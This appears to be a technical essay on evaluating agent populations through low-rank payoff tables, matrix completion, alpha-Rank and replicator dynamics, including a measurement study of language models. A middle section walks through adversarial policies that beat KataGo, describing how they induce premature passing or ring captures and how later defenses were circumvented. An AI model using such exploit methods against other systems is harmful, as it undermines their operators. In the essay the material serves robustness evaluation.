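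The earlier table's rank of 64 and k of 24 are very different from this result, though the game is nearly the same. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because squaring reduces the weight of small components. Noise in the simulated payoffs accounts for more. The populations also differ. Strang and colleagues varied a single agent slightly and excluded choices that no sensible player would make, such as folding the best card. When agents are this similar, small differences in their choices have nearly proportional effects on payoffs, which produces low rank. A population of poker players with very different styles might require more components.

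Strang and colleagues drew Blotto allocations from the whole range of possibilities, so their results don't depend on similarity. With 75 troops and three equally valuable battlefields, there are 2,926 allocations. Three disc games reproduced the payoff table to about 80% accuracy, six to about 90% and twelve to at least 95%. Only the overall winner counts in this version, so the argument about adding up battlefields can't explain why so few disc games are enough. Using more troops would add allocations but hardly any disc games, because the game approaches one in which commanders can send any fraction of their force to each battlefield.

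The three largest disc games represent different trade-offs. In one, an even spread beats concentrating on a single battlefield, a split between two battlefields beats the even spread, and concentration beats the split. For example, an allocation of 70, 0 and 5 beats one of 38, 37 and 0 by winning the first and third battlefields. The later disc games mostly repeat the first three on a finer scale, so an evaluator could stop at three to understand the game but would need more to predict close matches.

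In the Pokémon data, speed dominated the largest disc game, type dominated the second, and the fourth sorted characters by the generation of games in which they first appeared. Each generation tended to beat the one before, and characters with middling ratings were the most involved, which fits the spinning-top pattern. Stopping after two or three components would have missed this. However, Strang and colleagues used logistic regression to turn the battle records into a complete table, which smooths the results, so some of the order in the components may come from the regression.

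Strang and colleagues also mention a more general reason for low rank. If payoffs are a smooth function of the agents' traits, so that a small change in an agent changes its results only slightly, a modest number of components will usually approximate the table well. Average earnings in a negotiation may vary smoothly in this way. The approximation is less accurate for games in which a tiny difference turns a loss into a win, as the strict ordering shows.

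### What is known for language models

The closest measurement for language models comes from *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), which had models judge which of two answers from other models better matched a written set of values, such as universal kindness. One comparison used eight models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected about 30,000 judgments on 1,000 questions from Reddit.

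Each model j gets a list of d numbers, v_j, that describes its answers, and each judge i gets a list of d numbers, u_i, that describes what it pays attention to. Judge i's score for model j is

u_i1 v_j1 + u_i2 v_j2 + … + u_id v_jd,

and the difference between two models' scores determines which one the judge is likely to prefer. Another number for each judge captures how often it declares a tie. The table of scores has rank at most d. With d = 1, judges can differ in how strongly they feel but must rank the models in the same order or its exact reverse. With d = 2, they can weigh two qualities differently. With d equal to the number of models, each judge can have any scores at all.

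Chang and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, d, and tested each value on held-out judgments. Using all the dimensions often gave the best predictions, but they were only slightly better than with two. Two numbers per model and two per judge, plus the tie numbers, therefore captured most of what could be predicted. The small improvement from using all the dimensions suggests that the rest weren't pure noise.

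The scores in *EigenBench* differ from strategic payoffs because the judge gains and loses nothing, and neither answer is a response to the other. In bargaining, a low offer may be refused, and an agent's earnings depend on how both sides react over several rounds. The judges also share the same written values, unlike firms or customers who send agents to bargain, and this pushes their scores toward agreement and hence toward low rank.

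The payoff tables for language models described earlier provide more direct evidence, but they are small and noisy. The table below applies the noise floor to three of them. It assumes that payoffs range from 0 to 1 and that single runs vary as much as coin flips, the worst case. The last column gives the smallest shift at which a circular pattern among all the models would reach the floor. The formula is only rough for so few agents.

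| Study | Models | Runs behind an entry | Noise floor | Smallest shift that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoopEval* | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.47 |
| Shapira and colleagues | 13 | About 17 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Mammadli and colleagues | 10 | 300 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Only the data from Mammadli and colleagues would show a pattern that changes payoffs by five points out of 100. But their table covers ten models, so its rank can't exceed ten, and finding that three components suffice would reduce testing only a little. Low rank reduces testing enough to be attractive when there are fifty or more agents, and a table of that size needs enough distinct models to fill it.

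### Near-copies of one model

An evaluator can easily reach fifty agents by giving each of a few base models several sets of instructions. If the instructions make no difference, the payoff table will have low rank because many of its rows are identical. Suppose the fifty agents are ten exact copies of each of five models, playing a zero-sum game. Copies have identical rows, so the rank is at most five, and because antisymmetric tables have even rank, it is at most four. This is true however complicated the game is. The evaluator has learned only how five models play one another, and a sixth could behave in a way that none of the four dimensions describes.

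Uneven copying can also hide a component that is already in the table. Suppose a table contains two groups of three agents. Each group forms a rock-paper-scissors cycle of the same strength, and agents from different groups always draw. Two disc games describe this table, and each accounts for half the sum of squared entries. If each agent in the first group is replaced with ten copies, the ω of the first cycle becomes ten times as large. Its share of the sum is proportional to ω², so it rises to 100/101, or about 99%. An evaluator who keeps only the largest disc game then accounts for 99% of the sum, but predicts a draw between two agents in the second group when one of them always beats the other.

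Agents that share a base model can still differ substantially. Chang and colleagues combined five models with five personas, such as a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one, and had the 25 agents judge one another. The persona explained 79% of the variation in their scores, and the base model 21%. In another test, 20 historical personas of a single small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ended up far apart in two dimensions. The persona of Martin Luther King Jr. ranked as the kindest, and those of Lenin and Nietzsche as the least kind. Instructions also changed GPT-5-mini's profits in the pricing games, which suggests that agents sharing a base model can differ in strategic play too.

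An evaluator therefore has to compare agents' rows in the payoff table, not just count base models. Agents whose results are the same within sampling error can be grouped, with each group counted once before the rank is measured. A stricter check is to remove every version of one base model, find the components of the remaining table, and see whether they also describe the removed agents. If each new family of models adds a new component, the rank is low because the evaluator has tested few families.

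## Predicting untested pairings from a few tests

If a payoff table has rank two, each agent corresponds to a point in a plane. Two results are usually enough to find an agent's point, and its results against everyone else can then be calculated. The simplest way to organize the tests is to have every agent play the same few opponents, called anchors.

### Anchor opponents

Let a and b be the anchors, and let L_ij be the log-odds of agent i beating agent j. If the table is antisymmetric and has rank two, then

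L_ij = (L_ia L_jb − L_ib L_ja) / L_ab.

Agent i's result against agent a is the cross product of their points, which gives one equation for i's two coordinates. Its result against agent b gives a second. Together, the equations determine i's coordinates unless a and b lie on the same line through the origin, in which case L_ab is zero and the formula fails.

Suppose A and B are the anchors for the four imaginary agents. D's log-odds of beating A and B are −1 and 2, C's are 1 and −1, and A's log-odds of beating B are 1. The formula gives D log-odds of ((−1) × (−1) − 2 × 1) / 1 = −1 against C, a win probability of 27%, which is correct.

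A table of rank r needs r anchors. Write x_i for the list of agent i's results against them, and K for the small table of the anchors' results against one another. Then

L_ij = −x_i K⁻¹ x_jᵀ,

where K⁻¹ is the inverse of K. It exists as long as no anchor's row in the full table is a weighted sum of the other anchors' rows.

With 1,000 agents and rank four, the four anchors play one another and each of the other 996 agents. That makes 996 × 4 + 6 = 3,990 pairings out of 499,500, or 0.8%. A "handful of tests" is therefore enough for each new agent, but not for the whole population. No fixed schedule can use fewer pairings in general, because an antisymmetric table of this size and rank has exactly 3,990 free parameters.

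Anchors also work for bargaining and other games in which both sides can gain, if the evaluator records both payoffs. In the game where each agent gives a fixed gift to everyone it meets, one anchor is enough, because each agent gives the anchor the same gift it gives everyone else. When 30 buyers meet 20 sellers and a payoff matrix has rank two, every buyer can play two anchor sellers and every seller can play two anchor buyers. This takes 96 pairings instead of 600.

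### Anchors that are too alike

The formula amplifies the noise in real results. Suppose each of the five pairings used to predict D against C is played for 100 games. The predicted log-odds of −1 then have a standard error of about 0.67, so one standard error either way covers win probabilities from 16% to 42%. Playing D against C directly for 100 games would give a standard error of 0.23. Matching that precision through the anchors takes about nine times as many games per pairing, which is worthwhile only if the same anchor results help predict many other pairings.

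The problem gets much worse when the anchors are almost evenly matched, because the formula divides by L_ab. Suppose agent E at (1, 0.1), which is almost a copy of A, replaces anchor B. A's log-odds against E are 0.1, so dividing by them multiplies any error in the numerator by ten. D should win 31 of 100 games against E, but chance alone often shifts that count by four. If every other result is exact, 35 wins would lower D's predicted win rate against C from 27% to 6%, while 27 wins would raise it to 72%.

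Good anchors therefore have clearly different results. They also shouldn't win or lose nearly every game, since log-odds are least precise for lopsided pairings. An evaluator can use more anchors than the rank requires and fit each agent's coordinates by least squares, so that no single result has too much influence on the fit. Ten anchors for 1,000 agents would take 9,945 pairings, only 2% of the total.

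### Random pairings and matrix completion

Evaluators often have to work with existing results, such as the records of a league in which no agent has played everyone. Matrix completion estimates the missing entries by fitting a low-rank table to the measured ones. A common algorithm fits each agent's coordinates by least squares while holding the opponents' coordinates fixed, then fits the opponents' coordinates while holding the agents' fixed. It repeats these two steps until the predictions stop changing much.

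*Matrix Completion from a Few Entries*, by Keshavan, Oh and Montanari, presents another method, OptSpace. It fills the gaps with zeros, discards some results from agents that have unusually many, finds the largest components of what remains, and adjusts them to fit the measured entries. With m randomly chosen entries of an n-by-n table of rank r, the relative error is at most a constant times √(nr/m). Recovery can be exact if m is at least a large enough multiple of n log n, the rank stays bounded, and the table is "sufficiently unstructured".

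The logarithm arises largely because random selection leaves some agents with too few opponents. If an evaluator picks 4,000 pairings at random for 1,000 agents, the average agent gets eight opponents, but about 42 agents get fewer than four, which is too few to determine their coordinates at rank four. It takes about 8,500 random pairings before every agent is likely to have at least four opponents, more than twice as many as the anchors needed. But random pairings don't depend on a lucky choice of anchors.

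Du and colleagues use OptSpace to rank agents without playing every pairing. Their algorithm plays randomly chosen pairings and fills in the rest of the table, using a rank the evaluator chooses. It then applies α-Rank, which orders agents by how long an evolving population spends on each. They prove that, for n agents and a table of rank r, on the order of nr log n entries are enough. For 1,000 agents and rank four, nr log n is about 28,000, though the bound in the theorem is this figure multiplied by factors that depend on the table.

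One of those factors, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one, and it enters the bound to the sixth power. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where the two disc games have strengths of 3.08 and 0.73, that sixth power is more than 5,000. Another factor, incoherence, measures how concentrated the components are in a few agents. When results are noisy, the theorem also requires many games per pairing. For ten agents, its formula for that number contains a factor greater than 10²². The theorem therefore shows that enough games would work, but it doesn't give a practical number to play.

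In experiments on tables from real games, Du and colleagues reduced the number of entries that had to be tested by 60–80%, treating the recorded payoffs as exact. At that rate, each of the 888 AlphaStar agents would still have to play about 180 to 350 others. These savings are much smaller than the 99% that four anchors would give at rank four, mainly because most of the real tables are far from rank four.

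Completion can be useful even when a table is not close to low rank. *On Recovering the Best Rank-r Approximation from Few Entries* (Xu and Yuan, 2021) shows that a small sample can reveal the largest components of a full-rank table, even when those components approximate the table badly. An evaluator may therefore learn the main trade-offs in a game correctly and still mispredict many pairings.

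### Many weak components

Lee and Chen limit the sum of the singular values instead of the rank. Within that limit, they look for the antisymmetric table of log-odds that makes the recorded wins and losses most probable. Each step of their algorithm moves the table toward a better fit. If the sum of the singular values is then too large, the algorithm subtracts the same amount from each of them and sets any that would become negative to zero, which removes the weakest components.

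They prove that the mean squared error of the predicted win probabilities is at most a constant times

C √(1/(pn)).

Here n is the number of agents, p is the rate at which pairs play, and C is the limit on the sum of the singular values divided by n. The product pn is proportional to the number of games per agent, so if C stays the same, a larger population doesn't need more games per agent for the same accuracy. But halving the typical error takes 16 times as many games per agent, whereas four times as many entries are enough under the OptSpace bound for tables of exactly rank r. Lee and Chen also prove that no method can beat their rate by more than a constant factor on every table within the limit.

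The guarantee assumes that all pairs are about equally likely to play, and it bounds the average error rather than the error in any one pairing. To bound the error in every pairing, Lee and Chen must assume that the table has exactly low rank and that no agent lies too far from the origin.

They compared their method with the Bradley–Terry model on two sets of professional matches, holding out 30% of the matches for testing.

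| | StarCraft II | Men's tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that met in the training data | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Winners predicted correctly, Lee and Chen | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Winners predicted correctly, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

The limit C that gave the best predictions was about seven times as high for StarCraft II as for tennis. This fits Lee and Chen's explanation that StarCraft players can choose among many kinds of units and strategies, while tennis professionals must be good at everything. The flexible method's extra parameters did not improve its predictions for tennis, but they did little harm.

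Their finding that 70% of StarCraft triplets violate stochastic transitivity is weaker evidence of cycles. A table of independent random numbers would violate it in 75% of triplets, because a quarter would form cycles and two thirds of the rest would have margins in the wrong order. The improvement on held-out matches is better evidence that the extra structure is real, but it doesn't show how well the method predicts untested pairings. Lee and Chen held out individual matches, so a pair in the test data may also have met in the training data. The model also doesn't account for dates, although the records span 2010 to 2016, so a player who improved over those years could appear to be part of a cycle even if no playing style counters another.

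### Some predictions deserve more trust than others

Tests are rarely spread evenly. New agents have few results, and popular ones have many. Xi, Yu and Chen (2024), in *Entry-Specific Bounds for Low-Rank Matrix Completion under Highly Non-Uniform Sampling*, prove a lower limit on the error for a single entry. It is proportional to

σ √(r / t),

where σ is the noise in one result, r is the rank, and t is the expected number of tests in the entry's row or column, whichever is smaller. An agent with 200 tests is therefore no help in making up for an opponent with eight. The limit for that pairing is five times as high as for two agents with 200 tests each.

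Adding sparse data can make predictions worse, because an algorithm may distort the well-tested part of the table to fit a few noisy results elsewhere. Xi and colleagues instead complete a smaller table for each prediction, containing only well-tested agents and the two agents in question. In *Partial Matrix Completion*, Hazan, Kalai and colleagues fill in only a large set of entries that they can complete with high confidence. Leaving the other entries blank is more useful to an evaluator than filling them with bad guesses, because the blanks show where to test next.

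### Letting the results choose the next test

Some pairings affect the final ranking more than others. The algorithm in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* maintains a confidence interval for each payoff and keeps testing until it has determined the order of every two payoffs that α-Rank compares. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021) point out in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* that this wastes games on comparisons that can't change the ranking.

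The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over possible payoff tables, and hence over possible rankings. For each pairing, it simulates several results, updates the distribution after each, and calculates the entropy of the ranking. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when only one ranking remains possible. The algorithm then plays the pairing with the lowest expected entropy.

In one test, two good agents always beat two bad ones, and one of the good agents was slightly better than the other. Only the match between the good agents affects which agent α-Rank puts first. The algorithm from Rashid and colleagues concentrated its games on that match, while the confidence-interval algorithm divided its games between that match and the one between the bad agents. The benefit of this focus was small with four agents but clear with three good agents and five bad ones.

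Choosing one pairing among four agents took 80,000 computations of α-Rank, and the largest test used eight agents. That much computation may still be worthwhile when a single game takes hours. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) extends the problem to choosing both the agents and the task they perform, and proposes comparing algorithms by their average ranking error as results come in.

Neither algorithm needs low rank, but both take a lot of resources in large populations. The 2019 paper suggests adaptive testing when it is feasible to play every pairing at least once, and matrix completion otherwise. Rashid and colleagues note that a low-rank model could supply the starting distribution for adaptive testing, which would combine the two approaches. The algorithm could then skip a match between a weak agent and the best one, because the model would already predict that the weak agent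 has no chance of winning.

### A specialist that the other results can't reveal

Suppose fifty agents have evenly spaced Elo ratings, which predict that the best will beat the worst 99% of the time. The ratings are accurate for every pairing except this one, because the worst agent is a specialist that beats the best 97% of the time.

One disc game still accounts for more than 98% of the sum of squared log-odds, so the table looks very simple, but its exact rank rises from two to four. Four anchors can recover the table only if they include both the specialist and the best agent, which means the evaluator has to play the match between them. The specialist's other results are all consistent with an ordinary weak agent. An evaluator who plays a random 20% of the pairings has an 80% chance of missing the upset. Matrix completion theorems exclude such tables through the incoherence condition.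 The unusual component involves only two agents, so the bound requires more entries than the table contains.

This one result in 1,225 can change which agent people should choose. Two companies that care only about winning would both choose the best agent if the ratings predicted every result. With the upset, each company's equilibrium strategy is to choose the best agent about 50% of the time, the second-best 48% and the specialist 2%. The specialist is rarely chosen, but the risk of meeting it makes always choosing the best agent a poor strategy.

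### The program that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a specialist of this kind to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing itself, whereas the adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. It started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

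An earlier adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary. The new one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

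The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary.

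This cycle connects very strong and very weak agents, unlike the cycles among near-equals in the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues. It would have been hard to predict from results against other opponents. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it hadn't trained against, and a model fitted to those results would predict that it loses to KataGo as well. But even 6% is far too many wins for a beginner, since the best human players almost never beat these programs. An evaluator who checked which measured results fit the model worst would have had a reason to look further.

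### Defenses and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. A version from May 2023 won all 50 games against the original adversary when it searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

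*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of defense against newly trained adversaries. The first was KataGo's own approach. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

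| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row is a different adversary. The one that won 91% used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't legally recapture. All the others captured rings of stones in slightly different ways. More search helped against some of them. The adversary that won 81% won only 4% when its opponent searched 4,096 positions. The adversaries took much less computing than the programs they beat. The one that won 91% took 6% as much, and the one that won 42% took 26%.

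The nine rounds also show why such a contest is hard to compress. Each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and each attacker usually beat the current defender and all the earlier ones. If these patterns always held, a table of the ten defenders against the ten attackers would have full rank. Someone predicting from the first eight rounds would expect the newest defender to be safe, but the next attacker would beat it.

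*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network, which cut the original adversary's average success rate from 70% to 24%. That figure doesn't cover adversaries trained against the new network. KataGo's public training run had moved to transformer models by September 2026, but the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost most of its games to an adversary fine-tuned against it.

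### A held-out test that looks for upsets

Evaluators usually test predictions by hiding a random share of the pairings and averaging the error on them. If they hide 20% of the pairings among the fifty agents with one specialist, there is an 80% chance that the upset isn't among the hidden pairings. Larger random tests help, but they can still miss many serious errors. If 300 random pairings produce no serious error, the evaluator can be 95% confident that serious errors affect no more than about 1% of pairings, which is almost 5,000 pairings in a population of 1,000 agents.

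A better test uses the pairings where a wrong prediction would matter most. The evaluator fits the model without any games against the three strongest agents, except those needed to estimate these three agents' own parameters. The evaluator then records a prediction for every other agent against the three before playing those matches. With fifty agents, this takes 47 × 3 = 141 pairings, which are certain to include the specialist's win. The evaluator should report the largest errors individually and compare them with what sampling noise could produce, because an average would hide a single upset.

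Holding out whole agents also helps. The evaluator keeps only a new agent's results against the anchors, predicts its results in the remaining pairings, and then plays those pairings. Hiding single entries is an easier test because the fit can still use many other results for the same agent. If several agents share a base model, the evaluator should hold them all out together. Otherwise, the remaining near-copies will make the predictions look better than they would be for a new model.

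None of these tests would have exposed KataGo's weakness before 2022, because no payoff table included an agent that exploited it. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case, although many players had used KataGo since 2019. The evaluator therefore has to train an opponent against the strongest agent, use that opponent's results against the anchors to predict how it will do against the strongest agent, and compare the prediction with the actual result. With an upset as large as KataGo's, ten games would be enough to reject the prediction. If the trained opponent fails to win, the evaluator should report how much compute the training used, since a longer attack might still succeed.

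## From a payoff table to the behavior of a population

Predicting a population's behavior from its payoff table requires a rule for how the population responds to payoffs, and the right rule depends on the question. Evaluators usually use Nash equilibrium to find which mixes of agents would be stable, replicator dynamics to predict how the mix will change from week to week, and α-Rank to predict which agents will be common in the long run. These models can give quite different results for the same table.

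### A stable mix, a path and a long-run ranking

Let x_i be agent i's share of the population and M_ij its payoff when it meets agent j. If agents meet at random, agent i earns (Mx)_i = Σ_j M_ij x_j on average, and the average over the whole population is xᵀMx. A mix x is a Nash equilibrium if

(Mx)_i ≤ xᵀMx for every agent i,

so that nobody would gain by switching to another agent.

With log-odds as payoffs, the equilibria for the four imaginary agents A to D are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), (0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and every blend of the two, with shares in the order A, B, C, D. All four agents earn exactly zero against any of these mixes. The equilibrium condition therefore doesn't show which mix a population would reach, or whether it would reach one at all.

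Replicator dynamics describes the path. Each agent's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average:

dx_i/dt = x_i [(Mx)_i − xᵀMx].

*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) lists several processes that lead to this equation, including natural selection, imitation of successful neighbors, and a common learning algorithm that shifts probability toward choices that have earned high payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the average payoff xᵀMx is always zero. Starting from equal shares, A and C grow at a rate of 0.25, B shrinks at 0.5, and D is momentarily steady.

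α-Rank imagines a population of m individuals that all use the same agent. Now and then one individual switches to another agent at random, and the newcomer either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next switch. The probability that agent j takes over a population of agent i is

ρ_ij = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd)), where d = M_ji − M_ij,

or 1/m if d is zero. The number α sets how strongly payoffs affect who copies whom. With n agents, the population moves from i to j with probability ρ_ij/(n − 1) at each switch, and an agent's score is the fraction of time the population spends on it in the long run.

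If α is very large, a newcomer takes over the population whenever it beats the current agent. Only C can then replace A, and only B can replace C. Either A or D can replace B, and either A or C can replace D. The long-run fractions are 40% for C, 30% for A, 20% for B and 10% for D. Elo instead ranks A and C as tied for first and B last.

### Why low rank shortens the calculation

The log-odds between two of the four agents are the cross product of their points in the plane. Agent i's average payoff is therefore

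(Mx)_i = u_i v̄ − v_i ū,

where ū and v̄ are the averages of the two coordinates over the population. Each agent earns what it would earn against a single opponent standing at the average point. With equal shares, that point is (0.5, 0.25), and D, at (2, 1), earns 2 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.

Let U(t) and V(t) be the integrals of ū and v̄ from the start up to time t. Solving the replicator equation then gives

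x_i(t) = x_i(0) exp(u_i V(t) − v_i U(t)).

Two numbers determine every agent's share of the population, and the shares determine how those two numbers change. With 1,000 agents in the plane instead of four, there would still be only two equations to solve.

The same reduction works for any table of rank r. Such a table can be written as M_ij = Σ_k a_ik b_jk, with r terms in the sum. Agent i's payoff is then Σ_k a_ik z_k, where z_k = Σ_j b_jk x_j is a weighted average over the population. The integrals of these r averages over time determine the ratio between any two agents' shares. The population's average payoff is the same for every agent and cancels out of the ratio, so the reduction also applies to mixed-motive games.

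Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove a stronger result for symmetric zero-sum games, including games with a continuous range of possible agents, such as one for every possible bluffing frequency. An exact reduction to finitely many numbers exists if and only if the rank is finite, and a reduction that works for every starting population needs as many numbers as the rank. The numbers come in pairs, one pair per disc game, and each pair behaves like an oscillator that the other pairs can affect. If the rank is infinite, keeping only the largest disc games gives an approximate game that can be solved exactly.

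For the four agents, we can describe the path without a simulation. C's point is minus the sum of A's and B's, so the product x_A x_B x_C never changes. D's point is twice A's plus B's, so x_D/(x_A² x_B) never changes either. If the agents start with equal shares, these two quantities stay at 1/64 and 16. Since the shares must also add up to one, the population is confined to a single closed curve, which it goes around forever. D's share falls from 25% to about 4%, climbs back to 25%, and starts falling again.

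Over a full cycle, ū and v̄ each average zero, so the average mix is one of the equilibria. An equilibrium used as a forecast could match this average, but it would not match the actual mix at any moment in the cycle.

Exact copies of an agent have the same payoffs, so the ratio between their shares never changes, and one can treat them as a single agent with their combined share. Unlike in Nash averaging, the number of copies still matters if it gives that agent a larger starting share.

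### How many agents an equilibrium needs

Low rank also limits how many agents an equilibrium needs. In a zero-sum game of rank r, a mix of agents affects its opponents only through its average point in r dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in r dimensions is also a weighted average of at most r + 1 of them. So one can replace an equilibrium mix of hundreds of agents with a mix of at most r + 1 of the same agents that has the same average point. Opponents' payoffs don't change, so the new mix is also an equilibrium.

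The four-agent table has rank two. The equilibria at either end of the range use three agents each, and those in between use all four. The theorem guarantees that some equilibrium uses few agents, but a population may never come near it. For the Blotto table discussed earlier, which has rank 50, the theorem guarantees an equilibrium that uses at most 51 of the 1,001 ways to divide the troops.

For games that aren't zero-sum, *Games of Fixed Rank* (Kannan and Theobald, 2010) uses "rank" in the other sense mentioned earlier, the rank of the sum of the two players' payoff matrices. For any fixed rank, it gives an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game. This helps once both matrices are known, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to measure them. A zero-sum game with 1,000 agents has rank zero in this sense even if its payoffs are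 independent and random.

If each player's matrix has rank r, the sum of the matrices has rank at most 2r, so a game that can be measured with few samples also has low rank in Kannan and Theobald's sense. The converse does not hold, and reducing replicator dynamics to a few numbers requires each matrix to have low rank.

With mixed motives, a list of equilibria may also fail to determine the outcome. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, always defecting and tit-for-tat are both equilibria. Suppose a population contains only these two agents, with a share y playing tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat earns 3y + 0.9(1 − y) per round and always defecting earns 1.4y + (1 − y), so tit-for-tat spreads if y is above 1/17, or about 6%. Below that, defection takes over, so an evaluator has to know the starting mix as well as the payoffs.

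### What happens to errors in the table

Suppose every entry of an estimated table M̂ is within ε of the true one, and x is an equilibrium of the estimated game. Then for every agent i,

(Mx)_i ≤ (M̂x)_i + ε ≤ xᵀM̂x + ε ≤ xᵀMx + 2ε.

Nobody can gain more than 2ε by switching, so if the win probabilities are right to within three percentage points, the most anyone could gain is six percentage points.

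A small average error does not give this assurance. In the earlier example of fifty agents with evenly spaced ratings, the weakest agent is a specialist that beats the best one 97% of the time. A model that omits this upset gets one pairing wrong by 96 percentage points, but its average error over all 1,225 pairings is less than 0.1 points. In the model's equilibrium, everyone uses the best agent. Against that population, the specialist wins 47 points more often than the best agent would.

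The bound of 2ε limits what players could gain, but the mix can still be badly wrong. Suppose the four agents' growth depends on the share of games they win instead of on log-odds. D then wins slightly less than half its games against an even mix of A, B and C, and it eventually dies out. When D is rare and the other three are nearly even, its share falls by about 70% each time they go around their cycle. The best rank-two approximation is within two percentage points of every win probability, yet under it D breaks even and never dies out.

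Small errors in growth rates matter because they accumulate. If two agents' growth rates are each off by ε in opposite directions, the predicted ratio of their shares is off by a factor of e^(2εt) after time t. With ε = 0.03 and t = 50, that factor is about 20, even before counting how the wrong shares would change the other agents' payoffs. Predicting which agents will be left at the end therefore requires much more accurate growth rates than predicting the near future.

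α-Rank has a different weakness. With very strong selection, it depends only on who wins each pairing and not on the margin. The scores for the four agents would be the same if D beat B 50.1% of the time instead of 88%. At 49.9%, D's score drops to zero and the other three get a third each. Missing a large upset also matters. If the fifty rated agents had no specialist among them, the best would get a score of 100%. With the specialist it gets about 49%, and the second-best gets 25%.

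Low-rank structure helps little in predicting which agent wins a near-even match. A completed payoff table may predict most margins well but still get the sign of that match's margin wrong, and α-Rank depends only on the sign.

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* gives a number of games that makes such mistakes unlikely. The result covers the version of α-Rank with a separate population for each player, which compares how different agents do against the same opponents. If payoffs lie between −H and H, the smallest gap in any such comparison is Δ, and there are S line-ups and K players, then the ranking is exactly right except with probability δ when each line-up plays more than

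8H² ln(2SK/δ) / Δ²

games. Because fifty win rates against the same opponent must all fit between 0 and 1, the closest two are at most 1/49 apart. For two players with fifty agents each and a 5% chance of failure, the formula then asks for at least 59,000 games per line-up. Guarantees like this are cautious, and fewer games may well be enough, but halving the gap does quadruple the requirement. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no procedure that keeps playing until it is sure of their order can be certain to stop.

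Reporting a range for each score is often more sensible. The same paper shows how to calculate the highest and lowest score each agent could have, given an interval for each payoff. This is done by finding the outcomes of the undecided comparisons that keep the population on that agent for the most or the least time. The paper turns this into a shortest-path problem, which standard methods can solve. If D against B were the only undecided match among the four agents, D's score would lie between 0 and 10% and C's between 33% and 40%. D would rank last either way, so there would be no need to replay that match just to learn which agent is last.

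### A dispute over the cost of α-Rank

α-Rank needs a payoff for every possible line-up of agents, and N players who each choose among k agents can form k^N line-ups. Its running time is polynomial in the number of line-ups but exponential in the number of players. Researchers had presented α-Rank as efficient even for games with many players, but Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020) argued in *αᵅ-Rank* that this depends on what counts as the input. They also conjectured that finding the top-ranked line-up is NP-hard when the input is only the list of agents available to each player.

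α-Rank's developers replied that the input is the full payoff table, which is already exponentially large. Yang and colleagues compared this argument to calling the traveling salesman problem easy because it is quick to pick the shortest route from a list of all routes. Both sides are right under their own definitions of the input, but an evaluator also has to produce the table.

Yang and colleagues estimated that just building the table of transition probabilities for 20 players with eight choices each would cost about a trillion dollars, but their own operation-count formula, processor speed and price of $0.90 an hour give about $72,000. Memory is the real obstacle, since the table would have more than 10²⁰ nonzero entries and take up over a billion terabytes. Their alternative avoids storing the table by sampling line-ups at random. It handled a problem with about 33 million line-ups on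 one ordinary computer, though its worst case is still exponential.

The computation is manageable for pairwise tests. One population choosing among 1,000 agents has 1,000 states, and two populations have a million. It becomes impractical when many players interact at once.

### Agents that learn at different speeds

Replicator dynamics and α-Rank both assume that agents never change and only become more or less common. Agents that learn may behave quite differently. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating costs a player 0.5 and gives the other player 1. Each learner's strategy consists of two probabilities. Its reciprocity is the probability that it cooperates after the other player cooperated, and its forgiveness is the probability that it cooperates after the other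 player defected. At every step, each learner plays everyone and adjusts both probabilities slightly in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest.

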